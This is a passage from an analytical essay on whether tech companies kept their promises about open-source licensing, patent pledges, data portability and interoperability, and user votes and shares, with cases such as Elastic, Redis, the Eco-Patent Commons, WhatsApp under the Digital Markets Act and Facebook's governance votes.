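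AWS replied that it had offered all its changes to Elastic, and listed nine. It also counted more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the search library that Elasticsearch runs on. Nine changes are not many for a company that had built a business on Elasticsearch, though the work on Lucene helped Elastic too. DeVault thought Elastic was simply greedy, since it had "cleared half a billion dollars" the year before, but that was roughly its revenue, and it was still losing money. Amazon was a serious competitor, but Elastic had chosen a license that permits what Amazon was doing.

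AWS announced its fork the week after Elastic's announcement and named it OpenSearch. In 2024 Elastic partly reversed its decision by adding a third option, the Affero General Public License (AGPL), which counts as open source. Banon wrote that the 2021 change had worked, because Amazon had committed to the fork and customers had mostly stopped confusing the two products. He said he had known a fork would follow, although in 2021 he had stressed the importance of a unified community. The AGPL is stricter than the old Apache license, since a company that modifies the program and offers it over a network must publish its changes. Elastic has therefore restored a narrower version of the promise it withdrew in 2021.

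### HashiCorp

HashiCorp's main product, Terraform, lets companies set up cloud servers by writing code. Terraform used the Mozilla Public License, which requires anyone who distributes changed versions of its files to keep those files open. HashiCorp could relicense outside contributors' work only because they had signed its contributor license agreement. When HashiCorp asked them to sign, it said it was committed to a true open-source license for its noncommercial software.

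Smaller companies such as Spacelift, env0 and Scalr managed Terraform for customers and competed with HashiCorp's own service. In August 2023 HashiCorp, which was losing money, moved future versions to the Business Source License (BSL). It said that some vendors took advantage of its open-source work without contributing much to it. The BSL forbids competitors to use the software in rival products, but each release becomes open source after four years. Parker and Van Alstyne's model includes a similar waiting period, which the owner fixes in advance. Four years is a long time for software that needs constant security fixes, but HashiCorp can't extend the wait for versions it has already published.

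The competitors started a fork called OpenTofu from the last open version. Geerling's *Corporate Open Source is Dead* says that companies that depended on Terraform quickly switched to it. IBM backed another fork, OpenBao, which continued HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and keys. In April 2024 IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp, which gave it an interest in both the original program and the fork.

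### Redis

Redis is a fast database that keeps its data in a computer's memory. In August 2018 the company behind it restricted the license of some add-ons, and many people thought it had restricted Redis itself. Redis (2018) answered that the license "is BSD and will always remain BSD". In the same post, the company complained that cloud providers earned hundreds of millions of dollars from services based on code they hadn't developed, so this promise, too, came from a company that already felt pressure to break it. Redis's creator, Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, gave the same assurance and praised the company for helping him keep the core open.

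Salvatore Sanfilippo stepped down as the maintainer of Redis in 2020. For more than five years, the company behind Redis kept its promise to leave the program under the open-source BSD license. In March 2024 it moved new versions to the Server Side Public License (SSPL) and a restrictive license of its own. Eight days later, Amazon, Google and others backed a new fork called Valkey.

In 2025 Redis added the AGPL as a license option. In *Redis is open source again*, lennxa quotes a post by Sanfilippo, who had rejoined the company. He took a little of the credit and wrote that users would not accept the company's work without an open license. The choice fits poorly with what the company said in 2018, when it had just dropped the AGPL for its add-ons. It said the license didn't stop cloud providers from selling the add-ons as a service, and that some large companies forbade their programmers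 to use AGPL code. Companies with such a rule gain little from Redis's partial return to open source.

### What happened to the contributors

CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities, compared the three programs with their forks. The dates in the table come from the slides *Power Dynamics Rug Pulls Other Impact on Sustainability* (2025). The contributor figures come from an earlier version of those slides and from *Forked Communities*, by Walli, Foster and colleagues. These figures include only people who made at least five changes to the main program, or ten for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch.

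| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New license | February 3, 2021 | August 10, 2023 | March 20, 2024 |
| Fork | OpenSearch, 68 days later | OpenTofu, 26 days later | Valkey, 8 days later |
| Regular outside contributors, year before | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Their share of added code | Under 1% | Under 1% | 12% |
| Regular outside contributors afterward | Little change | Little change | None after 6 months |
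| The fork's regular contributors | 9 after a year, 7 of them from Amazon | 31 from 11 companies after a year | 29 from 10 companies after 6 months |

Elastic and HashiCorp lost almost no outside help because they had received almost none. Outsiders wrote only 12% of the code added to Redis but made 54% of the individual changes, so Redis depended on them much more than the first figure suggests. Eighteen of the 29 contributors to Valkey, a fork of Redis, had worked on Redis before. OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, was still active a year later even though none of its 31 contributors had worked on Terraform. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) concludes that a fork can succeed with few or none of the original contributors.

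A fork gives customers an alternative supplier, as a second source does in chip making. AMD had to reverse-engineer the 386 after Intel withheld the design, but OpenTofu's founders already had Terraform's code and didn't need permission to use it. Someone still has to pay a fork's programmers. Amazon, Google and Tencent could afford to maintain a large database, but a less popular program might not find such a backer. The counts cover only contributors, so they can't show how many customers stayed with the original product because switching was too much trouble.

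### What a foundation adds

A company that relicenses a program usually keeps the program's name. Redis Labs owned the Redis trademark, so the people who wanted to continue the open version had to rename it Valkey and persuade users that it was the program they already knew. If a foundation owns the trademark, a company that wants to leave has to start again under another name. A foundation can also give several companies a say in how the project runs.

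In 2014 Google released Kubernetes, which manages programs across large groups of servers. A year later it gave the project to the new Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software. Google was well behind Amazon in cloud computing and stood to gain from a common system that made it easier for customers to change providers. Amazon and Microsoft now sell Kubernetes services too. The Apache license still allows Google to build a closed version, but Google could not call it Kubernetes.

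Google was slower to give up control of Istio, a program it launched with IBM and the ride-hailing company Lyft in 2017 to manage traffic between the parts of large applications. IBM said the partners had agreed at the outset that Istio would go to the CNCF once it was mature. In July 2020, Google gave the trademark to a new organization it had set up, the Open Usage Commons, and IBM objected publicly that this fell short of open governance. The dispute was about control, since Istio's code was already open. Google changed course in 2022, and the CNCF accepted the project that September. If IBM's account is right, Google kept its promise, but two years after it gave the trademark to another organization.

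Amazon was also slow to share control of OpenSearch. In January 2021 it promised to govern the project with a community of contributors, and at the launch that April it said anyone could help make decisions. It did not hand OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation until September 2024. Walli and colleagues report that in the year before the transfer, 40 Amazon employees still wrote more than 63% of the added code, while six regular outside contributors wrote less than 13%. Valkey and OpenTofu started at the Linux Foundation and involved more companies from the beginning. The foundation may not be why they involved more companies, since groups of companies had founded both projects.

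Synadia tested the protection in 2025, when it tried to take back NATS, a messaging program it had given to the CNCF in 2018, so that it could release new versions under the BSL. The threat was serious because Synadia had never transferred the trademark. The CNCF publicly refused, and about a week later Synadia agreed to hand over the trademark and leave NATS open.

In December 2025, Anthropic made a similar transfer, giving its Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had just set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The protocol, released a year earlier, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside data and tools, and OpenAI and Google had already adopted it. The transfer gives other companies a say over the protocol but not over Anthropic's models. Anthropic earns its money from those models, which become more useful as more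 tools work with them, so it has had little reason to want the protocol back.

### Promises not to enforce patents

Open-source code can infringe a patent held by someone who didn't help write the code. In January 2005 IBM promised not to assert about 500 of its patents against open-source software. It had a business reason to do so. Within four years, its revenue from Linux-related services had grown from almost nothing to twice what it earned from patents, according to the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, whom Contreras cites.

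Contreras sorts patent pledges by what the company wants from other people.

| Type of pledge | What the company wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Others adopt a technology it favors | IBM's 500 patents |
| Collective action | Others make the same pledge | Cisco's promise to stop selling patents to firms that profit by suing |
| Voluntary restraint | A regulator or court worries less | Google's assurances to the US Justice Department while it was buying Motorola Mobility |
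| Philanthropic | The public thinks well of it | A promise by 33 web companies not to strike first with software patents against firms of under 25 people |

Contreras divides inducement pledges into three kinds. A company may want others to use a shared standard such as Bluetooth, to build on a platform it controls, or to enter a young market in which it leads. He puts Tesla's 2014 pledge in the last group, since Tesla would sell more cars if other manufacturers helped create a network of chargers and parts suppliers. He thinks the law should bind companies most firmly to inducement pledges, because other people invest money in response to them. The categories overlap, though, and a company may make its motives sound more generous than they are.

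IBM's pledge became inconvenient in 2010, during a dispute with TurboHercules. The French company wanted to sell a service built on an open-source program that imitates IBM's mainframe computers, and it had complained about IBM to the European Commission. IBM sent it a list of patents that the program might infringe, including two of the 500 it had pledged. After programmers protested, IBM repeated that it would not sue any open-source software over the pledged patents. IBM kept its word even though mainframes were one of its most profitable businesses. But it gave up little bargaining power by doing so, because more than 100 other patents on the list were not part of the pledge.

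Tesla limited its pledge with the phrase "good faith". The law professor Adam Mossoff suspected at the time that Tesla could still sue any company that made a patent claim against it, which would make the pledge an ordinary exchange of licenses. Tesla's later legal terms confirmed this and added other conditions. A company loses its protection if it asserts any intellectual property right against Tesla, asserts an electric-vehicle patent against anyone else, challenges a Tesla patent, or sells a knock-off of a Tesla product. A start-up with no patents could easily accept these terms, but a large car maker would have to stop enforcing its own electric-vehicle patents against anyone in return for the use of Tesla's.

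Patent pledges are also weaker than open-source licenses because a company can sell a pledged patent to someone who never made the promise, whereas anyone who downloads open-source code receives the license with it. In 2011 Nortel, a bankrupt telecommunications company, proposed to sell about 4,000 patents free of earlier obligations. Several manufacturers objected that this could cancel the licensing commitments Nortel had made to standards bodies. The buyers, who included large manufacturers, agreed to honor the commitments.

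The Open Invention Network buys patents with money from a few founding members and licenses them for free to any company that promises not to use its own patents against Linux. More than 1,000 companies had joined when Contreras wrote. A member that broke this promise could lose its free license, so the license works like one of Williamson's hostages.

### The Eco-Patent Commons

In January 2008 IBM, Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony founded the Eco-Patent Commons to share inventions that could help the environment. Thirteen companies eventually pledged 248 patents on 94 inventions. They irrevocably promised not to enforce the patents against anyone whose use of an invention saved resources, cut pollution or otherwise helped the environment, though they could still retaliate against a company that sued them first. *Green Technology Diffusion* (Contreras, Hall and Helmers, 2018) examined whether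 the scheme helped the inventions spread.

The researchers couldn't measure use directly because the commons had no record of it. They counted how often later patents cited the pledged ones, since inventors and patent examiners cite earlier work that a new invention builds on. Citations vary with a patent's age and field, so the researchers compared 90 of the pledged inventions with 94 others from the same years, technical classes and patent offices. They checked whether citations to the pledged inventions rose relative to the comparison group after the pledged inventions joined the commons. This method allows for the possibility that companies had pledged their weaker patents.

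The pledged patents did not catch up with the comparison group in citations. By 2017 they had received about 15 citations each on average, compared with 29 for the comparison group, and the gap existed before the pledge. In a model that accounted for the usual rise and fall in citations over time, pledged patents received about 25% fewer citations both before and after the pledge, and the estimated effect of the pledge was close to zero. The estimate rules out a large increase in citations, but not a 10% increase.

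Citation counts also leave out any company that used an invention without patenting something new, which is much of what the founders had hoped for. The researchers tried to fill this gap by writing to inventors whose patents cited a pledged one. Ten answered their questions, and none had known that the pledged patent was in the commons. But all ten worked for companies that had joined the scheme, so their answers are weak evidence about outsiders.

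Interviews with seven of the thirteen companies help explain the result. The website listed patents by company instead of by technology, and some of the numbers were wrong. Nobody offered technical help. Several interviewees had expected users in developing countries to benefit, but the companies held no pledged patents in low-income countries, so people there had always been free to use the inventions but lacked the know-how.

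The commons did not make users register, for fear of putting them off. As a result, its members could not show their managers that anyone was using the patents, and the publicity faded because there were no success stories. No company added a patent after 2011. DuPont and Hitachi left in 2013, and IBM closed the scheme in 2016, apparently without objection from the other members. Contreras and colleagues also blame the lack of paid staff to run and promote it.

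About 82% of the pledged patents were no longer in force by July 2017, and nearly half of those had lapsed because their owners stopped paying the renewal fees. This didn't harm users, since anyone may use an invention once its patent has lapsed, but it suggests the owners had not given up much. Xerox pledged a patent on cleaning contaminated soil when four of its five versions had already expired, and the fifth expired within a year and a half. Other companies did pay to keep their patents in force, including Fuji Xerox, which had patented a process for treating wastewater.

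The companies kept their promise, but they never had much to gain by breaking it. Under the rules of the commons, a pledge stays in force even after the company that made it leaves or the commons itself closes. The patent that Hitachi pledged in 2011 should therefore still be free to use, but Contreras could find no record of which patent it was.

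## Did promises of data portability and interoperability let users leave?

Portability promises have let users take copies of their data, but they have rarely let anyone leave a social network without losing touch with the people on it. A company that dislikes Redis's new license can switch to Valkey and carry on much as before, but someone who leaves Facebook with a complete copy of their account still has to persuade their friends to follow. European law has opened some services further than their owners had offered, though its most ambitious requirement, which applies to WhatsApp, has so far produced only two small partner apps.

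### Why a copy of the data is not enough

A user who wants to leave a service may be able to download their data, have it sent directly to a new service, or use the new service to stay in touch with people on the old one. Companies have been most willing to offer downloads and least willing to offer the third option, which requires interoperability.

Suppose Ana has 3,000 photos and 40 friends on a social network and wants to join a smaller rival. She can download her photos and upload them to the new network, or use a direct transfer to avoid those steps. The photos remain just as useful regardless of who else has joined. But her contacts arrive as a list of 40 names, and if only two of those people use the new network, they are the only ones she can talk to there.

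Economists call this a network effect: a service becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. If each friend Ana can reach is worth 1 a month to her, and the new network's better features are worth 5, she gets 40 a month by staying and 7 by leaving, because she can reach only two friends on the new network. Rebuilding her albums by hand might add a one-time loss of 10. Portability would spare her that loss, but she would still lose 33 every month. If the two networks were interoperable, she could reach all 40 friends from the new one and would get 45. She would also get 45 if all her friends moved with her, but each of them has the same reason to wait for the others.

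Email users can switch providers without losing their messages or their ability to reach people. Lisa Dusseault, writing for the Data Transfer Initiative (2026), a nonprofit that promotes data transfers, recalls copying all her messages to her laptop and then to a new provider. Both providers used IMAP, a common standard for reading mail. She could also keep writing to everyone she knew, because email providers deliver each other's messages.

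### Takeout and the Data Transfer Project

Google was early to promise that users could leave easily. In 2007 a group of its engineers in Chicago formed the Data Liberation Front, which aimed to let people move their data into and out of any Google product. Its founder, Brian Fitzpatrick, argued that a company that can't trap its users has to keep improving its products. In 2011 the group released Takeout, which lets people download data from several Google services at once.

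Google has kept its promise to let users export their data, and Takeout, its export tool, now covers many more services than it did at first. Google has reported an average of 8.2 million exports a month. That figure doesn't show how many people left, since an export leaves the account in place and many users only want a backup. Google also had little reason to break the promise. It earns most of its money from search advertising, and a rival search engine gains little when one person brings over a file of old queries.

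In July 2018 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter announced the Data Transfer Project, open-source software for moving data directly between services. Each company writes one program that translates its data into a common format and another that reads that format. Ten services therefore need 20 programs, rather than the 90 one-way connections they would need if each connected separately to every other. The project had 18 contributors when Apple joined in 2019, according to iMore's *Apple joins Google and Facebook in Data Transfer Project*.

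The Data Transfer Initiative now maintains the software. Its founding partners are Apple, Google and Meta, but not Microsoft or Twitter. Users of iCloud Photos could transfer their pictures to Google Photos for several years before Google offered transfers in the other direction, which the Data Transfer Initiative (2024) announced in July 2024. A month later, the Data Transfer Initiative (2024) announced playlist transfers between Apple Music and YouTube Music. These move a user's selection and order of songs but not the music library itself. Apple takes three to seven days to send photos to Google, partly to check who made the request, and warns that features such as Smart Albums may not carry over (Apple, *Transfer a copy of your iCloud Photos collection to another service*).

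These services are useful, but there are few of them for a project that began in 2018. The Data Transfer Initiative's *DTI Annual Report 2025* (2025) records no new partners that year and no significant support from charitable funders. The organization had five full-time employees and drew on its reserves to expand. It had begun work with Amazon and the storage company Synology on more photo and video transfers. It judges its impact by factors such as public knowledge, reputation and working products, not by how many people complete a transfer. The transfers it has announced involve photos and playlists, where Ana could already manage without her friends.

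### Testing the European right to portability

Since May 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right to receive the data they provided to a company in a format that other software can read, and to have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. The Data Transfer Project appeared two months after the right took effect, so it's hard to say how much of it was voluntary.

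Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues (2021), in *Data Portability between Online Services*, tested whether someone could use the right to data portability to switch services. Between January and September 2020, three of the researchers requested their data from 182 services, chosen from the most visited websites in Germany and services where they already had accounts. They used a download button or request form where one existed and sent an email otherwise. They recorded how long each service took, what it sent and in what format. They also searched the menus and help pages of 190 services for any way to import data.

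| Test | Services | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent data within the legal time limit | 135 of 182 | 74% |
| Also used a suitable format | 69 of 182 | 38% |
| Also included everything the user had provided | 52 of 182 | 29% |
| Offered any kind of import | 44 of 190 | 23% |
| Offered import for all main functions | 13 of 190 | 7% |
| Offered to import another service's portability file | 0 of 190 | 0% |

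The median wait for an export was four days, compared with 19 in a similar study from 2018, although the share of services that answered in time had hardly changed. But even users who received a perfect file usually couldn't import it into another service, because the right to data portability requires companies to hand data over but not to accept it.

Syrmoudis and colleagues found that popular services exported more kinds of data than smaller ones and offered more ways to import it. Economic theory had led them to expect popular services to share as little data as possible. They think the large companies could safely share more because no system existed for moving the data directly to a competitor. This is plausible, though the researchers couldn't test it. Most smaller services had not built import tools, even though they had the most to gain from them. Financial services had the highest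 share of full imports, very likely because a separate EU law requires banks to help customers switch accounts.

Security was uneven too. Of the 135 services that sent data, 31 asked for no proof of identity, and most of these replied to the researchers' email with the file. An impostor might have obtained it as easily. Regulators had not enforced portability strictly either. In November 2020, a public tracker of GDPR fines listed none against an online service for violating the right to data portability.

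The test was limited because the researchers had created some of the accounts only days earlier. They could check whether an export included what they had typed or uploaded, but not whether it included everything the company had observed about them. They also didn't try using the new service over time after a transfer. Still, these limits can't explain why no service offered to import a portability file. Syrmoudis and colleagues also cite a model by Lam and Liu in which a right to take data elsewhere can strengthen the leading company, because people give that company more data when they expect to be able to take it with them.

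Kuebler-Wachendorff, Luzsa and colleagues (2021) found that consumers had barely heard of their right to data portability. More recent research has looked at developers, whose services would receive the data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law whose main duties took effect in March 2024, requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to provide continuous, real-time access to a user's data when the user asks. MyData's *Interoperability and the DMA in Action* (2024) examined developers' attempts to use the resulting APIs. It found that verification was so great an obstacle that the European Commission, which enforces the law, might have to press gatekeepers to improve it.

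Gatekeepers have a good reason to check developers, as the Cambridge Analytica case showed, but each can make its checks as slow as it likes. The Data Transfer Initiative has therefore built a registry through which a developer can be vetted once, for any company willing to rely on the result. Meta now uses the registry's findings when it decides who may use its portability APIs, according to the Initiative's *DTI's Data Trust Registry is now post-pilot* (2026). Portability can also be useful to people who aren't leaving a service. Helmit, a German developer in the registry, scans children's social media data on the family's own device and alerts parents to signs of grooming or bullying.

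The DMA has also made it easier to change phones. In December 2025 Apple and Google announced a way to move data between iPhones and Android phones during setup. MacRumors' *EU Takes Credit for Apple and Google's Upcoming iPhone-Android Data Transfer Tools* (2025) reported that the Commission called this a "direct result" of the law. Apple's side arrived in early 2026 and moves messages, contacts, photos and some apps, but not health data or locked documents, according to Information Age. Both companies already had apps for attracting each other's customers, but the law gave Apple a reason to help its own customers leave.

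### Moving to another AI assistant

Ana's friends don't need to use the same AI assistant as she does, so an exported file could be nearly all she needs to leave one. Without it, she would lose the assistant's knowledge of her. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* argues that companies increasingly gain a lasting advantage from understanding individuals over time instead of from the size of their networks. If so, they will have more reason to hold on to that knowledge as it accumulates.

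Users can now move some of their data. In August 2024 the AI company Inflection began letting users export their conversations with its assistant, Pi, in a structured format it had designed with the Data Transfer Initiative. Other companies' exports were a "hodgepodge", according to the initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024), and there was no common format for imports.

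Anthropic and Google have since found a way to import a user's "memory", the facts and preferences an assistant has stored, without the old provider's help. The user gives the old assistant a prepared request to write out what it has stored about them, then pastes the answer into Claude or Gemini. The method is easy, but the user can't tell whether the old assistant left anything out. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes imports as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

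Google went further in March 2026 by letting people import whole conversations into Gemini (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). Users download a compressed file from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it to Google, which accepts up to five files a day of up to 5 gigabytes each. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the company uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. Someone who switches for better privacy might not want that. Google initially excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, though it later launched the tools in the UK. People in the excluded countries had a legal right to take their chats out of ChatGPT but couldn't use Google's tool to bring them into Gemini.

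Direct transfers between assistants remain rare. Chris Riley, director of the Data Transfer Initiative, wrote in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) that he saw no plausible technical obstacle to them. He hoped companies would keep offering raw exports but could not be certain. That September he called progress inconsistent and very incomplete. He also noted that it is now less clear what an export should contain, because an AI agent's information about its user may be in files, connected tools and permissions as well as in chats.

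Little of what the companies have promised on portability has hurt their business so far. They are competing for new users, and an import tool helps them win some. The promises will be harder to keep once a company stands to lose much more from users leaving than it can gain from new ones.

### Three promises to connect with rivals

Google Talk, launched in 2005, used XMPP, an open standard for chat. From 2006 its users could exchange messages with people on other companies' XMPP servers, much as people can with email across providers. In May 2013 Google introduced a replacement, Hangouts, that didn't connect to those servers, and it later phased out Google Talk.

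Google complained that spammers had been sending its users contact requests from outside servers, and it had restricted such requests earlier in 2013. It also complained that few large companies had opened their networks in return. Larry Page, then its chief executive, objected that Microsoft had just connected its service to Google's without allowing the reverse. The second complaint is fair, because a company that opens its network alone helps its rivals' users but not its own. But many small XMPP servers exchanged messages with Google in both directions, and Google could have kept those connections.

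Apple never made FaceTime an open industry standard, though Steve Jobs said it would when he introduced the video-calling program in June 2010. He said Apple would go to the standards bodies the next day. A patent company, VirnetX, sued Apple that summer and won $368 million from a jury in 2012, and Apple changed how FaceTime routed its calls. The lawsuit is a reasonable excuse for delay, since Apple could hardly offer a standard that used someone else's patent, but it is a weaker excuse for the years that followed. In 2021 Apple let people with Android phones and Windows computers join a call through a web link, but someone with an Apple device still has to create the link.

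Meta has done better with Threads, its competitor to Twitter. When Meta launched Threads in July 2023, it promised to connect the service to other networks through ActivityPub, the standard used by Mastodon and similar services. Adam Mosseri, who runs Threads, said that people who left should be able to take their audience with them. In 2024 Meta began letting users share their posts with those networks and see replies, and by mid-2025 users could follow people there in a separate feed. By then Meta had kept its promise to connect Threads, but users who wanted to leave still couldn't move their followers to another service.

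A newcomer like Threads also has the most to gain from openness. Connecting to Mastodon gave Threads some content and goodwill when Twitter was far larger. Meta made no comparable voluntary promise about WhatsApp, which already had around two billion users.

### WhatsApp under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA requires Meta to connect WhatsApp and Messenger, free of charge, to other messaging apps that ask, and to meet reasonable requests within three months. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* gives network effects as the reason for this duty. The requirements cover messages between two people on WhatsApp from March 2024, group chats from September 2025, and voice and video calls from September 2027.

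When the duty began, Meta (2024) described its preferred design, in which the other company's app connects directly to WhatsApp's servers. The app encrypts messages with the Signal Protocol, which WhatsApp also uses, or with something equally secure. WhatsApp then delivers them using its own chat protocol, which Meta says derives from XMPP, the standard that Google had abandoned. An outside company can use WhatsApp's protocol only after signing an agreement with Meta.

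The first two apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, didn't connect to WhatsApp until November 2025. Neither was a major competitor. BirdyChat, a Latvian app for work conversations, had raised €1.7 million and opened to everyone in May 2026 with 50,000 people on its waiting list (PPC Land, 2026). BirdyChat said about 40 million WhatsApp users in Europe would see a notice about it in their settings. Group chats followed only in December 2026, and BirdyChat, by then renamed Balsio, was the only app that supported them. Stan (2026) takes this as a sign of how slowly the rules are giving users real choice. Meta isn't solely to blame for the delay, since it had said that groups would have to wait until its partners were ready.

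WhatsApp users also have to turn the feature on, and it works only in Europe. If a tenth of Ana's 40 friends turned it on, she could reach four of them from another app. Meta can defend the opt-in as protection against unwanted messages, but it preserves most of the network effect the law was meant to weaken.

### Are the security and spam arguments sound?

Meta's strongest argument is that encryption protects a message on its way, but Meta can't guarantee what another company's app does with it after it arrives. Someone who trusts WhatsApp might not know that a friend's app keeps unprotected copies. This risk is real, and Signal and Threema, competitors known for privacy, both declined to connect to WhatsApp because they feared it would weaken their protections. But the risk justifies warning users and setting security standards for partners, which Meta does, rather than refusing all connections.

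Meta says it needs a direct connection to the other app to see technical signals that help it detect spammers and scammers. It has discussed letting partners place their own server in between, on extra conditions, but warns that this would also expose information about who is talking to whom. Meta's preferred design exposes the same information to Meta, and users of the rival app may have chosen it to avoid Meta. Spam is still a serious problem for any open network, as email providers and Google Talk discovered. Email providers responded with filters and sender checks, and kept delivering each other's mail.

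### Have legal duties achieved more than promises?

| Service | Where the commitment came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Talk | Google's own choice, 2006 | Withdrawn, beginning in 2013 |
| FaceTime | Apple's promise, 2010 | Never carried out |
| Threads | Meta's promise, 2023 | Connection kept; moving followers not carried out by mid-2025 |
| WhatsApp | EU law, from 2024 | Two small partner apps, in Europe only |

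Legal duties have achieved more than voluntary promises where openness threatened a large network. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) presents third-party chats throughout as compliance with the DMA, and the company limited them to the region where the law applies. This is strong evidence that the law, not goodwill, opened WhatsApp. After Meta shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, the Commission used its legal power to order their return in June 2026. Developers who lost their Twitter or Reddit access had no authority that could order it restored.

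But requiring companies to connect with competitors doesn't ensure that any competitor is worth connecting to. The European Commission (2026) counts the launch of new messaging apps among the law's successes. The apps did launch, but calling this a success is generous given how small they are, and the Commission is judging its own work. The European consumer organization BEUC, in *Cosmetic compliance* (2026), says gatekeepers still probably break the law far too often for consumers to get its full benefits.

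The Commission has been more cautious about social networks, where Ana's problem is worst. Its April 2026 study found no clear demand from consumers or businesses for connecting them, and found that connecting them could strengthen the leading companies, according to MLex's *Social media platform interoperability not a priority for users, EU study says* (2026). The Commission left social networks out of the duty, a choice that Gullo (2026) criticized in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Gullo argued that connected networks would give people more privacy and flexibility. The slow start on WhatsApp supports the Commission's doubts about demand. But few people have ever been able to leave a large social network and keep talking to everyone there, so a survey can't easily show how many would do it.

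## Did users and workers get the votes and shares they were promised?

Users and workers mostly did not get the votes and shares they were promised. Facebook let users vote on its rules for less than four years, and no vote ever bound the company. Reddit's investors never handed over the shares they had offered to users, Juno canceled its drivers' stock when the company was sold, and an Airbnb subsidiary still holds the shares meant for hosts. Votes and shares are most useful to people who can't easily leave a service, because they can't pressure the company by going elsewhere.

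### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook adopted terms of service that would have let it keep data from closed accounts. Users protested, and the company went back to the old terms. Zuckerberg then promised that users could comment on future changes and vote on them if enough people commented. The result would bind Facebook only if at least 30% of active users voted, and would otherwise be advisory.

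| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 200 million | Over 900 million | Over 1 billion |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | 60 million | 270 million | 300 million |
| Votes cast | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.32% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Majority | About 75% for Facebook's proposal | 87% against | 88% against |
| Facebook's decision | Adopted its proposal | Adopted its proposal | Adopted its proposal |

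Facebook followed its users' votes only when they agreed with the company. After the first vote, it waived the threshold and treated the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). That suited the company, since most voters had chosen the new documents it wanted. In June 2012 most voters rejected its proposals, but Facebook pointed out that the result was only advisory and adopted the changes the same day, according to its statement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*.

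In December 2012, Facebook users voted on proposals that included abolishing such votes. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, announced that 589,141 people had voted to keep the existing policies. For them to succeed, 300 million users had to take part, about 450 times the actual turnout. Facebook ended the voting system and offered users other ways to comment, such as online question sessions with its privacy staff. It argued that the old rules, under which 7,000 comments could force a vote, had rewarded the number of comments over their quality.

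Facebook had a fair reason not to let the voters decide, because such a tiny, self-selected group was poor evidence of what a billion people wanted. But Facebook had set the turnout threshold itself. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that its general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said in 2009 that the company would lower the threshold. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reports only that he said it would consider doing so. The threshold was still 30% three years later, when meeting it required five times as many voters. Facebook could also have put its proposals to a random sample of users. About 1,000 answers would have shown what users thought to within roughly three percentage points. ITPro quotes researchers who had called the first vote "democracy theatre" before the polls closed.

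### Libra

Facebook made a more ambitious promise to share control in June 2019, when it announced a digital currency called Libra. An association in Geneva would run the currency, and Facebook would have the same rights and duties as every other member. The association started with 28 members and hoped to have about 100. No member could have more than one vote or 1% of all votes, whichever was larger. At first the members would run the computers that recorded payments. Within five years of the launch, the association would start opening that job to anyone, as Bitcoin does.

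Even with equal votes, Facebook would have had more influence than an ordinary member. Its engineers had designed the system, and it planned to put its own Libra wallet in Messenger and WhatsApp, which had far more users than most other members could bring. But the arrangement was never tested in practice. Governments and central banks feared that Libra would weaken their control over money and help criminals move it, and in October 2019 PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and several others left the association. In April 2020 the association dropped its plan to open the network, after regulators raised concerns about a system in which no particular person or company would be responsible for stopping illegal payments.

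The association renamed the project Diem in December 2020, then sold its technology to Silvergate, a California bank, in January 2022 for about $182 million. The association had never launched a currency, so the five-year period never began. Facebook never carried out either promise, though regulators were more responsible for that than Facebook was. Facebook had released the code under an open license, and former employees used it to build a new network, Aptos.

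### The Oversight Board

Meta, formerly Facebook, has kept one promise to share control. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in October 2020, reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law, and must apply the ruling to identical posts in the same context when technically feasible. Meta must also respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations, but it does not have to follow them.

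Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling, but the trust will eventually need more, and Meta decides whether to give it. Users do not elect the board's members, who are mostly academics, lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Users can appeal to the board, but it hears only a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals.

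In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. Meta could have asked the board for an opinion first, as it had on other policies, but it didn't. The board had no power to stop the changes. That April it criticized Meta for making them hastily and for not saying whether it had studied their effect on human rights. In the same set of rulings, it ordered Meta to take down three posts that had supported violence during riots in the United Kingdom, and Meta had to obey that order.

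The board's advice has had some effect. For example, Meta now tells more users which rule they broke because the board asked it to. But the board's rulings on single posts require very little of Meta, and Meta kept full control over policies that affect billions of posts.

### Do users lose power as a platform grows?

Facebook was much more willing to give way to users in 2009 than in 2012. In *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms* (2025), the political scientist Steinsson offers a general explanation. A young platform needs to attract users, who could join a competitor instead, so their threats to leave are serious. As the platform grows, users find it harder to organize a protest and harder still to move together to another service. The owner then worries more about advertisers, who can boycott the platform, and governments, which can regulate it. Users can keep their power only if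 they secure it early through rules or institutions that make it easy to act together.

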